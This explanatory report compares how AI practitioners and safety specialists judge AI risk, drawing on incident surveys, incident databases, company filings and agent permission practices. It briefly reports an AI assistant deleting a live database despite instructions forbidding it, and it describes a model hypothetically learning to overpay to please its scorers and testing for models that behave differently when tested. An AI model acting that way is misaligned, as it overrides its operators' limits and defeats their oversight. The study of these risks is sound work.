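# How practitioners and safety experts judge the risks of AI

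## Who are the practitioners and the experts, and what does each group judge?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is. Those who deploy it in companies tend to worry about wrong answers, leaked data and software with more permissions than it needs. Specialists in AI risk share these worries but also give substantial weight to disasters that few people in ordinary AI jobs have encountered anything like, up to human extinction. Part of the gap is a real difference of opinion, and part arises because people use one word for several things or compare answers to different questions.

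### One agent, two jobs

Suppose an online shop handles refunds with an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through other software. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy and sends the refund through the payment system. The shop rents the underlying large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) from an AI company and adds its own instructions and permissions.

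A practitioner and a safety expert both have a professional opinion on whether a shop's AI agent can safely handle refunds. The practitioner is the shop's engineer, who monitors the agent's logs. She wants to know how many refunds went to the wrong person, whether a customer can talk the agent into a bigger refund, and whether the agent can open records it shouldn't. If something breaks, she probably hears about it the same afternoon.

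The other person works for the AI company, or for an outside body that evaluates models, and doesn't know about the shop. Before the model is released, he tests whether it will help a stranger write malware and whether it behaves the same way when there are signs that it is being tested. While she judges one system in one place, he judges a component that may end up in thousands of shops, as well as in banks and hospitals, and he can't list all its uses.

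A practitioner is someone whose job is to build, deploy, secure or run AI systems in an organisation. A safety specialist works on the risks of AI in technical research, evaluation or governance. An AI researcher is anyone who publishes on AI or machine learning, whether or not they study its risks. For example, a professor who has spent twenty years making image recognition faster is an AI researcher but not a safety specialist.

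These groups overlap considerably. A security engineer who attacks her AI company's model before release is both a practitioner and a safety specialist. If she publishes her methods, she is also an AI researcher. A manager who approves an AI agent's budget but never opens its logs belongs to none of the three groups. A headline about what "AI experts" think could therefore be based on the views of almost any mix of these people.

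"Practitioner" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. CASMI's *AI Safety*, a workshop report from a machine-intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University, uses the word for people in medicine, law and journalism, where AI systems come from outside the profession. The report's medical concerns include stolen patient data, biased algorithms and doctors who rely on the software until their own judgement weakens. An engineer watching error logs could easily miss this weakening of judgement. The report also criticises testing that ignores how people use a system in practice, which could apply to the work of either of the two people above.

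### One wrong refund

A fault is a wrong output or action by a system, whether or not it hurts anyone. For example, a customer returns a $60 kettle, and the agent misreads the order and approves a $600 refund to someone else's card.

If the payment system holds every refund above $500 until a clerk has checked it, and the clerk cancels this one, the fault becomes a near miss, meaning that it could have done damage but did not. Without the hold, the shop loses $600, and the woman who returned the kettle is still waiting for her $60. The fault has then caused harm, which means damage to people, property, rights or institutions.

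An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The cancelled refund can therefore count as an incident if the clerk writes it up, even though nobody lost money, while the paid refund will not appear in any database if nobody reports it. We include near misses following *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which describes the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, as covering both harm and near misses. Other collections define incidents differently.

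Risk is how likely the next refund is to go wrong and how much damage that would do. Even if the agent ran for a month without a fault, the shop would still face that risk.

Professionals often confuse risks with harms. *Risks vs. Harms*, an opinion piece by Pownall and Kanayama (2025), collects some examples. A Microsoft classification lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. In the kettle story, the missing hold on large payments was an inadequate fail-safe, but it lost no money until there was a wrong refund. A paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch lists security breaches alongside lost money, though a breach may hurt no one. Pownall and Kanayama also slip when they define risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which leaves out every risk that never comes to pass. They argue that companies prefer to talk about risks because it draws attention away from harms the companies have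 already done. That may be true of some companies, but the piece gives no example.

Even with agreed terms, the kettle refund could be classified in two ways. Slattery and colleagues gathered 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications and sorted them into 24 types. One type is lack of capability or robustness, which covers the refund if the agent couldn't parse an order with two items in it. Another is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Specialists call this misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. That would be the cause if training had rewarded the model for happy customers and it had learned to overpay because overpaid customers say thank you. The loss is $600 either way, and the engineer can contain both problems with a cap on refunds. She may never find out which one she had. The specialist would very much want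 to know, because a model that has learned to please whoever is scoring it may do the same somewhere with no cap.

Lack of robustness makes up 9% of the entries that Slattery and colleagues collected and appears in 56% of the documents, while AI pursuing its own goals makes up 7% and appears in 48%. These figures measure how often authors wrote about each risk, so they show that both are mainstream topics in the literature, but not which is more common or more dangerous. The average document mentioned only 8 of the 24 types of risk, and the most thorough mentioned 19, so a questionnaire built from a single list will probably leave out most of the risks its respondents might have named.

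### Four questions that surveys blur

A survey on AI risk may ask any of these:

1. What worries you most?
2. How likely is it?
3. How bad would it be?
4. What should be done first?

These questions can have very different answers, even though they sound alike. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, and in one of every 2,000 it sends an average of $80 to the wrong place. That makes 50 bad refunds and a loss of $4,000 a month. There is also a one in 1,000 chance each month that somebody tricks the agent into handing over the whole customer database, at a cost of $4 million. The expected loss from that is also $4,000 a month.

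Much of the professional literature measures risk as expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Hansson, in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, calculates that a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people, plus a 2% chance of one that kills a single person, comes to 0.07 expected deaths. He also quotes a 1985 calculation about nuclear power. The worst meltdown that analysts normally considered would kill 50,000 people, with a probability of one in a hundred million per reactor per year. That comes to 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, which the calculation put at only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents.

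The engineer could accept every figure for her shop and still give almost any answer to the first question. She might name the refunds because she deals with fifty a month, while the database theft would happen about once every 83 years on average. Or she might name the theft because she would lose her job over it. On the fourth question, she might put the theft first because removing the agent's access to the database takes an afternoon, while fixing the refunds takes until spring. What to do first depends on what a remedy requires and who can apply it, which are separate from how dangerous something is.

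Multiplying probability by harm is less reliable for the specialist, who has no monthly count for an event that has never happened and so must judge its probability. When the harm is very large, that judgement greatly affects the result. If an event would kill eight billion people, the expected harm is 8,000 deaths at a probability of one in a million and eight million at one in a thousand. Two specialists who disagree only about the probability will therefore reach very different conclusions. They also need to say how many deaths they count as a catastrophe, since studies use very different thresholds.

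### Slovic's experts and Slovic's public

Psychologists studied gaps of this kind long before AI was a public worry. The best-known account is Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which drew on surveys that asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, handguns and X-rays. Experts' ratings followed estimated annual deaths fairly closely. Lay people's ratings did not, although they could estimate the deaths fairly well when asked. Their ratings correlated with two other qualities. Slovic called the first "dread", meaning how uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly imposed a hazard feels, and the second "unknown", meaning how new, invisible or slow to show its effects it is. Nuclear power scored high on both, and two of the lay groups ranked it first among thirty hazards, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

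Experts and the public also ranked environmental problems differently. Ann Bostrom writes in *Risk Perceptions* that experts in a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public put chemical waste disposal and water pollution highest. The study and the polls were separate, so some of the difference may come from what each one asked.

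The scheme has drawn heavy criticism, which is a reason for caution in applying it to AI, whether specialists are cast as the calm assessors or as the ones driven by dread. Rowe and Wright's *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences that also correlate with judgements of risk. For instance, if the experts in a sample are mostly well-paid men, their low ratings may have little to do with expertise.

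In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) argues, from his reading of several decades of research, that dread and novelty explain little about perceived risk, and that experts perceive risk in much the same way and at much the same level as everyone else. But he finds that experts rate a risk far lower than the public does when they are responsible for managing it. An expert's employer also seems to matter, since toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

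Practitioners fit neither of Slovic's groups. His lay people knew most hazards from the news, while the engineer knows her agent's habits from its logs. His experts could check their estimates against tables of annual deaths, but she has only a few months of records from one shop. She also manages the risk she is rating, and Sjöberg found that experts in that position gave lower estimates. His evidence comes from other technologies, so whether this holds for AI is a guess. If it does, her calm about the agent is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and the same goes for the judgment of a specialist who rates a model that his own employer sells. An outside specialist doesn't have that reason to underestimate the risk, but he may overestimate it because his job exists because of the danger.

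### The dispute of 2023

The public argument about AI risk has mostly been about a different distinction, between harms that AI does now and catastrophes it might cause later. Both concerns are older than 2023, but they came into open conflict that year. In March, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called for a temporary halt to development. In May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had spoken publicly about the dangers, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute objected that "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and that researchers had been warning of real, present risks for years (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023).

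Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. According to the preamble on the center's *Statement on AI Risk* page, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to show how many experts shared that concern.

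The sentence is weaker evidence of what experts think than its fame suggests. It addresses the fourth survey question, about priorities, but not the second, about likelihood, since a signatory could put the chance of extinction at one in two or one in a thousand. The signatories also chose themselves, so their number doesn't show what share of AI researchers agreed.

In June the journal Nature replied with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It said that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also said that such talk lets a narrow set of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both complaints are about the effects of talking about extinction, so both could be right even if the danger were real. In July Price and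 Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, disagreed with critics who wanted to set the question aside or treat it as one for the distant future. That August Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued in TIME for discussing both present harms and extinction, as the Center for AI Safety's press release had already done in May. Most of the people in this debate were academics, journal editors or heads of AI companies, and engineers who run refund agents had very little part in it.

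## What has gone wrong in deployed AI systems?

In 2026 several firms asked the people who run AI in organisations, or their bosses, what had gone wrong. Most of these firms sell something meant to prevent such problems, and their headline figures for the share of organisations that had an incident range from 54% to 98%. Public databases, compiled mainly from news reports, are a second source of evidence, and the risk warnings that listed companies give their investors are a third. The three sources disagree, largely because the people who compile them count different things.

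### Four surveys

The highest figure comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), in which 98% of organisations had already experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident". Economist Enterprise, the business-services arm of The Economist's publisher, did the research with support from Rubrik, which sells software for monitoring AI agents and undoing their mistakes.

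The technology advisory firm Gartner got almost the same answer from managers of IT infrastructure. According to IT-Online, 95% of the managers' organisations had faced at least one agent-related incident in the past 12 months. Gartner sells research, one-to-one guidance and help with choosing tools and providers, so managers worried about these incidents are likely customers.

Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) found a much lower figure, with 54% of organisations having confirmed an AI-related security incident. Another 24% suspected one but couldn't confirm it. Check Point sells security products and offers the kind of architecture the report recommends.

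IBM (2026), which sells cloud computing, AI and consulting, reported that the organisations in its survey had an average of 54 agent incidents in a year. The number matches Check Point's percentage only by coincidence.

| Survey | Sponsor's business | Who answered | What counted as an incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, via IT-Online | Research, advice, help with choosing tools | 298 infrastructure and operations leaders, US and UK | An "agent-related incident" in the past 12 months | 95% had at least one |
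| Economist Enterprise, with Rubrik | Rubrik: agent monitoring and rollback | 804 executives, vice-president or above, at firms with revenue of $500 million or more, all running agents | A "disruptive agent-related incident", with no time limit | 98% had at least one |
| Check Point | Security products | 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals | A security incident related to generative AI, with no time limit | 54% confirmed one, 24% suspected one |
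| IBM | Cloud, AI, consulting | 2,000 senior technology executives, 33 geographies | An unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct, in the past year | Average of 54, of which 17% were of high severity |

Suppose all four surveys had asked about the online shop's refund agent after it approved $600 for a $60 kettle and a clerk cancelled the payment. IBM's wording covers that error because a person had to correct something unintended. Economist Enterprise would count it only if the vice-president who answered the survey considered it "disruptive" enough, and he probably doesn't know it happened. Check Point asked about security, so it wouldn't count the error unless somebody had tricked the agent. But if a clerk had pasted the day's orders into a chatbot that the shop hadn't approved, Check Point would count that as an incident and the other three probably wouldn't, because no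 agent was involved.

Unapproved AI use of that kind was the most common incident in Check Point's survey, at 41%. AI-generated content used in an attack, such as a phishing email or a deepfake, was second (37%), though these incidents may not involve any failure of the victim's own AI. Leaks of sensitive data to or through AI services were third (32%). IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* says the term could mean anything "from a deleted database to a tricked chatbot".

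Survey results are closer when the surveys ask about roughly the same thing. The insurer QBE asked 400 decision-makers at US companies with 100 to 2,000 employees about cyber incidents in which they believed the attacker had used AI. Risk & Insurance's *Agentic AI Is Supercharging Commercial Espionage and Fraud* (2026) reports that 29% had experienced one in the past year. This is close to Check Point's 37% for AI-generated content in attacks, given that Check Point set no time limit. Both figures depend on victims' guesses about whether the attacker used AI.

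Wording can't explain the whole spread, though. Nearly every firm in the Economist Enterprise survey met the "disruptive" test, even though it sounds stricter than IBM's. The results also depend on who answered. All 804 executives in the Economist Enterprise survey worked at large firms with agents already running. In Check Point's sample, only 64% of organisations had agents at least in a pilot, so more than a third could hardly have had an agent incident.

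Asking whether a firm has had "at least one" incident also hides how many it had, since a firm with four incidents gives the same answer as one with four hundred. If incidents struck every firm at random at the same rate, an average of three a year would mean that 95% of firms had at least one, because the chance of having none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. An average of four would give 98%. The Gartner and Economist Enterprise figures are therefore consistent with the typical firm having three or four incidents a year, but also with IBM's figure of 54, if incident rates differ enough between firms.

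Check Point adds its 54% and 24% together and reports that 78% of organisations have either had an incident or can't rule one out. It treats the uncertainty as evidence in itself. The 24% is evidence of poor monitoring, and only 5% of respondents said their security tools could reliably tell legitimate AI activity from suspicious activity. But a suspicion that nobody can check may or may not be an attack, so the 78% is not a count of incidents.

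The word "failure" can be just as ambiguous. Gartner (2026) reported in April that infrastructure leaders most often see AI fail when it is supposed to repair IT systems automatically or manage workflows through agents. These failures include projects that stalled because they never did what managers expected, and such projects may never have put anyone at risk. Of the leaders who had setbacks, 38% blamed persistent gaps in skills, and 38% named poor or scarce data as a direct cause.

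### Nine severe incidents a year

Of the four sets of figures, only IBM's indicates how many incidents occur. The average firm in its survey has 54 agent incidents a year, and 17% of them are high severity, which is about nine a year or one every forty days.

IBM calls an incident severe if it took more than four hours to contain, but containment time can be a poor guide to damage. On this scale, a five-hour hunt for a duplicated invoice would be severe, while the shop's agent handing over the whole customer database would not be if the engineer cut it off after twenty minutes. Check Point let respondents judge severity for themselves. Its chart appears to show that only 8% of organisations had ever had a severe incident, while 19% reported a moderate one as their worst and 27% a minor one. IBM's figure of nine severe incidents a year for the average firm is compatible with Check Point's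 8% only because "severe" means something different in each.

It is hard to work out how many of the 54 incidents exposed data. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the full report from the IBM Institute for Business Value, lists the main business impact as data exposure or a security breach in 37% of cases, cascading system failures in 33%, compliance trouble in 17% and lost trust in 13%. These add up to 100%, so each incident has one main impact. A chart in the report shows these percentages beside the total of 54, which would mean 20 data exposures or breaches a year. IBM's press release lists them under the severe incidents, which would mean about three. The second reading seems more natural, since a slip that someone fixes in minutes often has no business impact, but the difference is large for anyone setting a security budget.

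Other surveys don't settle the question. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that agent incidents had led to data exposure in 61% of cases and operational disruption in 43%. These add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently name several consequences, whereas IBM recorded only one. Token Security, which sells tools for managing the accounts that software agents use, sponsored the Alliance's survey. In IBM's *AI investment in UKI is set to surge* (2026), firms in the UK and Ireland also averaged 54 incidents, 16% of them severe, but the share that led to data exposure was 47%.

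A few very large organisations with hundreds of incidents each could account for much of IBM's average of 54. The respondents' organisations have between 250 and 800,000 employees, with an average of about 33,500 employees and $14.4 billion in yearly revenue or budget. A shop with one refund agent should expect far fewer than nine severe incidents a year.

The report's figures give a rough incident rate. Firms expected to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, so they had about 1,200 then. That makes one recorded incident a year for every 22 agents, and one severe incident for every 130. IBM also says that each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. At only 100 a day, 1,200 agents would make about 44 million decisions a year, or roughly 800,000 for every recorded incident. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because firms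 probably had fewer agents for most of the year in which the incidents happened.

The shop's hypothetical agent made 50 bad refunds a month, or 600 a year. Real agents may be far more reliable, but it seems more likely that most small faults never reach the executive who answers IBM's survey. For example, a customer complains, someone in support reverses the payment, and no one calls it an incident. Respondents also can't report faults that no one noticed.

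IBM uses its figures to argue for building controls into AI systems instead of relying on committees and manual approval. It reports that firms that did so had 25% fewer incidents, and ran 16 times as many agents as firms with manual governance. If both comparisons are with the same group, the firms with built-in controls had about one twenty-first as many incidents per agent. Controls alone probably don't explain such a large gap. Firms with so many agents may count small scripts that others would leave out, or may have more experienced staff. IBM warns that its results show associations and don't prove causes.

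Three of the four surveys asked leaders, who are not always the people closest to the system. The IT company Riverbed surveyed both leaders and technical specialists. ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* reports that 42% of all respondents were confident in their employer's governance and oversight of AI, compared with 36% of the technical specialists. The gap is small and concerns confidence rather than incidents, but it suggests that executives may answer slightly more optimistically than engineers.

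The managers Gartner surveyed sound even more relaxed. Although 95% of their organisations had had an incident, 70% of the managers believed that their agents were operating within safe boundaries. Those answers can be consistent, because an agent with permission to send refunds stays within its boundaries even when it sends one to the wrong card, though some of the managers may be contradicting themselves. Their confidence is harder to defend given that only 15% had automatic circuit breakers to stop an agent whose errors were escalating.

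### What reaches the databases

Public databases depend much less on what organisations choose to admit. Curators choose the events in the AI Incident Database and in a similar collection called AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news reports about AI incidents and hazards. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three collections and removed the duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor.

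At 54 incidents each, IBM's 2,000 organisations would have had 108,000 in a single year, twelve times as many as the merged databases hold for more than a decade. The comparison is a little unfair, because Allmendinger and colleagues kept only events in which an AI system had contributed to harm, while IBM also counted harmless mistakes. Even so, IBM's severe incidents alone come to about 18,000, and hardly any of them can have made the news.

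The databases therefore miss most of what happens inside companies, and the incidents they do record are a skewed sample. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that media coverage favours large, English-speaking companies. Of the 1,901 incidents that the team could compare with company filings, the companies had reported fewer than 2%.

The OECD's monitor also includes warnings about harm that hasn't happened. One entry, OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), covers a news report about a survey from Rubrik, the company that later supported the Economist Enterprise study. According to the entry's explanation, no agent had harmed anyone, but the report is classified as a "hazard" because harm could plausibly follow. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's reports for actual harm before counting them, but the raw total includes this vendor's warning, so it is not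 a count of accidents.

### Counts without a number of uses

The number of recorded AI incidents is rising. Incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to listed companies rose from roughly 50 a quarter in 2021 to about 95 a quarter in the first half of 2026. This increase alone doesn't show that AI became twice as dangerous.

To know that, one would need to know how often people used it. Suppose refund agents caused 10 recorded incidents in a year when they handled a million refunds, and 30 a few years later when they handled ten million. The count tripled, but the rate fell from 10 per million refunds to three. Suppose also that journalists became more interested in AI and went from writing up a quarter of the incidents to writing up half. Then the true rate fell even more, from 40 per million to six. With different numbers, the rate could have risen. Incident databases don't record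 refunds that went well, so a reader can't tell from the count whether the rate rose or fell.

Rates exist for some narrower problems. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of generative AI prompts with a high risk of exposing sensitive data doubled from 2% to 4% in a year. In business services, the share was 5.91%. Because these are shares of all prompts, growth in AI use can't by itself explain the increase. But they don't show how many of those prompts led to a leak that hurt someone. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, as cited by IT Brew, found that 67% of users who accessed AI services from a company device did so through a personal or other non-corporate account. That figure doesn't show how often harmful leaks followed, either.

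### Where does an incident belong?

Classification can change the picture as much as counting. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs an AI Incident Tracker that sorts incidents into seven broad domains. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used its data as of 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
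|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

In this table, only 42 of 1,498 incidents (2.8%) are classed as trouble between people and AI systems. Allmendinger and colleagues also recorded whether each harm arose in the system's own capabilities, its interaction with people, or its wider effects on society. They placed 472 of their 1,901 matched incidents (25%) in human interaction, about nine times the MIT share.

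Some of the difference comes from the sample, since the 1,901 incidents all involve companies listed in the US. The two categories are also defined differently. In the MIT data, each incident is assigned to one domain based on the kind of risk it represents, so human-computer interaction includes only incidents that weren't assigned to fraud, discrimination, misinformation or another domain. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded the kind of risk separately from where the harm arose, so a fraud can also count as a harm that arose in human interaction.

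Suppose a customer talks the refund agent into paying him twice. The case could count among the 567 involving malicious actors, or as a system failure, because the agent should have resisted. It could also be classed as a problem with the interaction, because the harm arose in a conversation between a person and a machine. All three descriptions are accurate, but each suggests a different remedy. A manager who sees a malicious actor might pay for fraud checks, while one who sees a problem with the interaction might redesign the conversation. Because one case can fit several categories, a category's small share of a database doesn't prove that the problem is small.

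The MIT coders also rated how serious each incident was, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democracy. That makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in all. Giudici and colleagues then measured how unevenly these ratings were spread, using versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated. A harm is concentrated if almost every incident causes none of it and a few cause a lot. The finding is a reason not to judge these harms by the typical incident, but it doesn't show that they are the most common or the worst.

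### What listed companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the US must warn investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A misleading statement can lead to a lawsuit. Their filings are therefore a rare case in which companies have to put their AI risks in writing. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the risks in these filings with what later went wrong.

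The team collected 18,229 filings, dated between January 2015 and September 2026, from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. A large language model sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the 24 types of risk from the repository by Slattery and colleagues. For 1,901 incidents, the team could check whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next regular filing.

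In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of risk in one filing before the event and one after. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Alphabet didn't mention that type of risk in either filing.

Companies warned of the relevant risk both before and after 845 incidents (44.5%). For 99 incidents (5.2%) they warned only afterwards, and for seven they had warned beforehand but dropped the warning by the next filing. For the remaining 950 (50.0%), they gave no such warning before or after.

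Whether companies disclosed a risk depended heavily on the kind of harm. When a system failed, made errors or came under attack, companies disclosed that type of risk before or after the event in 67% of cases. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and concentration of power, they did so in four of 169 incidents (2%). Chance doesn't explain the difference. The team tested this by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year, and repeated the shuffle 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms on average, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data.

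The 50% figure depends on how closely a warning must match an incident. The share of incidents without a warning falls to 42% if matching uses seven broad domains instead of 24 types, and is still 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. A human coder agreed closely with the language model's labels on a sample of 100 incidents, with a kappa score of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

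Disclosure has improved quickly, but only for some harms. The share of all incidents without a warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For system failures, it fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26, but for social harms it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since then.

Allmendinger and colleagues think the pattern arises because some harms are more likely than others to cost companies money. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere. When disinformation damages public debate, no particular person has a claim. Fraud seems to fit as well. Scammers have run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, for example, and the victims lose money but the platform rarely does. Companies never warned of the relevant risk in 42% of fraud cases. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the team could see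 what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. A missing warning also does not show that a company broke the law, since the harm may have been too small to matter to its investors.

The surveys may well have the same blind spot. IBM's four kinds of impact are data exposure, system failure, compliance trouble and lost trust, all of which hurt the firm. A customer's three-week wait for her $60 fits none of them unless she complains. An executive could answer IBM's questions honestly and still leave out much of the harm that his company's agents do to other people.

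Companies that only deployed someone else's AI system, as the online shop did, disclosed the least. They had warned of the relevant risk in advance in 24% of cases, compared with 58% of cases where the company had supplied the system. Deployers may think that a general warning about faulty products covers them, even though the supplier of a rented model can change it without telling them.

These results give little information about companies that aren't on the stock market. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the US regulator. Many of these involved OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

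## How do practitioners decide that a fault has become a real danger?

The engineer who runs the online shop's refund agent can't investigate every odd line in its logs, so she has to decide which faults are a nuisance and which could do real damage. She makes much of that decision before launch, when she chooses what the agent may do without approval. Withholding a permission makes an agent slower and less useful, so the permissions a team withholds are good evidence of what it fears.

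### What teams don't let their agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these choices. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and collected 306 responses to an online survey, 86 of them about systems in use or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so most results come from far fewer than 86 answers.

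Most of the agents had little autonomy. Of 60 systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect real work.

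Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on human evaluation and 52% used a second language model as a judge. None of the interviewed teams trusted such a judge on its own. In a typical setup, an expert reviews the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates problems in a company's software, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Three teams used sandboxes, one put a layer of its own software between the agent and the live tools, and one gave the agent the same access rights as the employee using it.

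These precautions suggest that teams most fear an agent making changes that are hard to reverse. A wrong sentence in a bug report wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a wrong command on a live database can destroy the company's data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. With read-only access, the assistant could not have deleted the database even if it ignored its instructions.

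Limiting the number of steps addresses a different problem, the way one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step independently has a 98% chance of going right, a ten-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a fifty-step task only 36% of the time. Pan and colleagues also heard other reasons for these limits, such as keeping response times down, so a step limit isn't always a safety measure.

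Teams also consider who sees the fault, and they seem to expect the same wrong answer to do more harm when it reaches a customer than when it reaches an employee. About half of the systems (52%) served the organisation's own employees. Interviewees said they launched agents internally first because mistakes had less serious consequences there and colleagues could step in.

Restricting what an agent can do does little to stop leaks. An agent with read-only access to customer records can still show them to the wrong person, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data. The interviewed teams said they put correctness before security and got much of their security from these restrictions. The team that copied its employees' access rights admitted that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

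Pan and colleagues have thin survey evidence for calling reliability the top challenge. Of 29 respondents, 38% (about 11 people) ranked "core technical performance" first, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for governance. But "core technical performance" covers speed, scale and computing costs as well as reliability. Respondents were also ranking obstacles to building an agent, and a fault can be very dangerous without slowing development. Many of the participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the results describe some capable teams better than they describe the industry.

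Organisations may have loosened these limits since. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. A quarter named a written definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio thinks that firms put off such limits until they understand the agent better, and that they rarely reach that point.

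### From a fault to a loss

If teams rely so heavily on people and permissions, the quality of the model can't be the only thing that determines how dangerous a system is. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express this by splitting the probability in expected harm into two parts:

Expected loss = P(fault) × P(harm | fault, automation) × average severity

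The first term is the probability that the system makes a mistake. The second is the probability that a mistake leads to harm, given how much the system does without human control.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20 faults. If a clerk's review stops 90% of the faults, two reach customers. A looser review that stops only 40% would let 12 through. At $80 each, the daily loss would rise from $160 to $960, although the model would score the same on any accuracy test. Two engineers whose shops review refunds differently could therefore disagree about whether the model is dangerous, and both could be right about their own shops.

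Srivastava and Sah measure automation by who makes the decision, how easily a person can override it, and how quickly anyone notices a mistake. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and the highest of the three is the system's level of automation. A shop that uses an AI agent for refunds might have a clerk approve each one (0.5) and a button that stops the agent at once (0.1). But if nobody notices a wrong payment for three weeks (0.9), the system's level is 0.9, because a stop button is little use if nobody knows anything is wrong.

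The paper gives the example of a lender that decides 1,000 credit applications a month, with a fault in 3% of them. With almost no human review, 85% of the faults cause harm, which is 25.5 harmful faults a month. With human review, 15% do, which is 4.5 a month. If each harmful fault costs $50,000, review saves $1.05 million a month and costs $100,000. These figures are illustrative, and the paper has no data on how much harm review prevents in practice.

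The formula also depends on assumptions that may not hold, such as that the fault rate stays the same when automation increases. Srivastava and Sah discuss the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 lost $440 million in 45 minutes after new software reactivated old code. They concede that the high level of automation may have discouraged careful testing, in which case it raised the probability of a fault as well as of harm.

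A bigger problem is that their calculation for Knight Capital treats the loss on one day as the average over many launches. They work backwards from the $440 million loss to a 98% probability that the software launch would fail, but the loss that day would have been just as large if only one such launch in a thousand went wrong.

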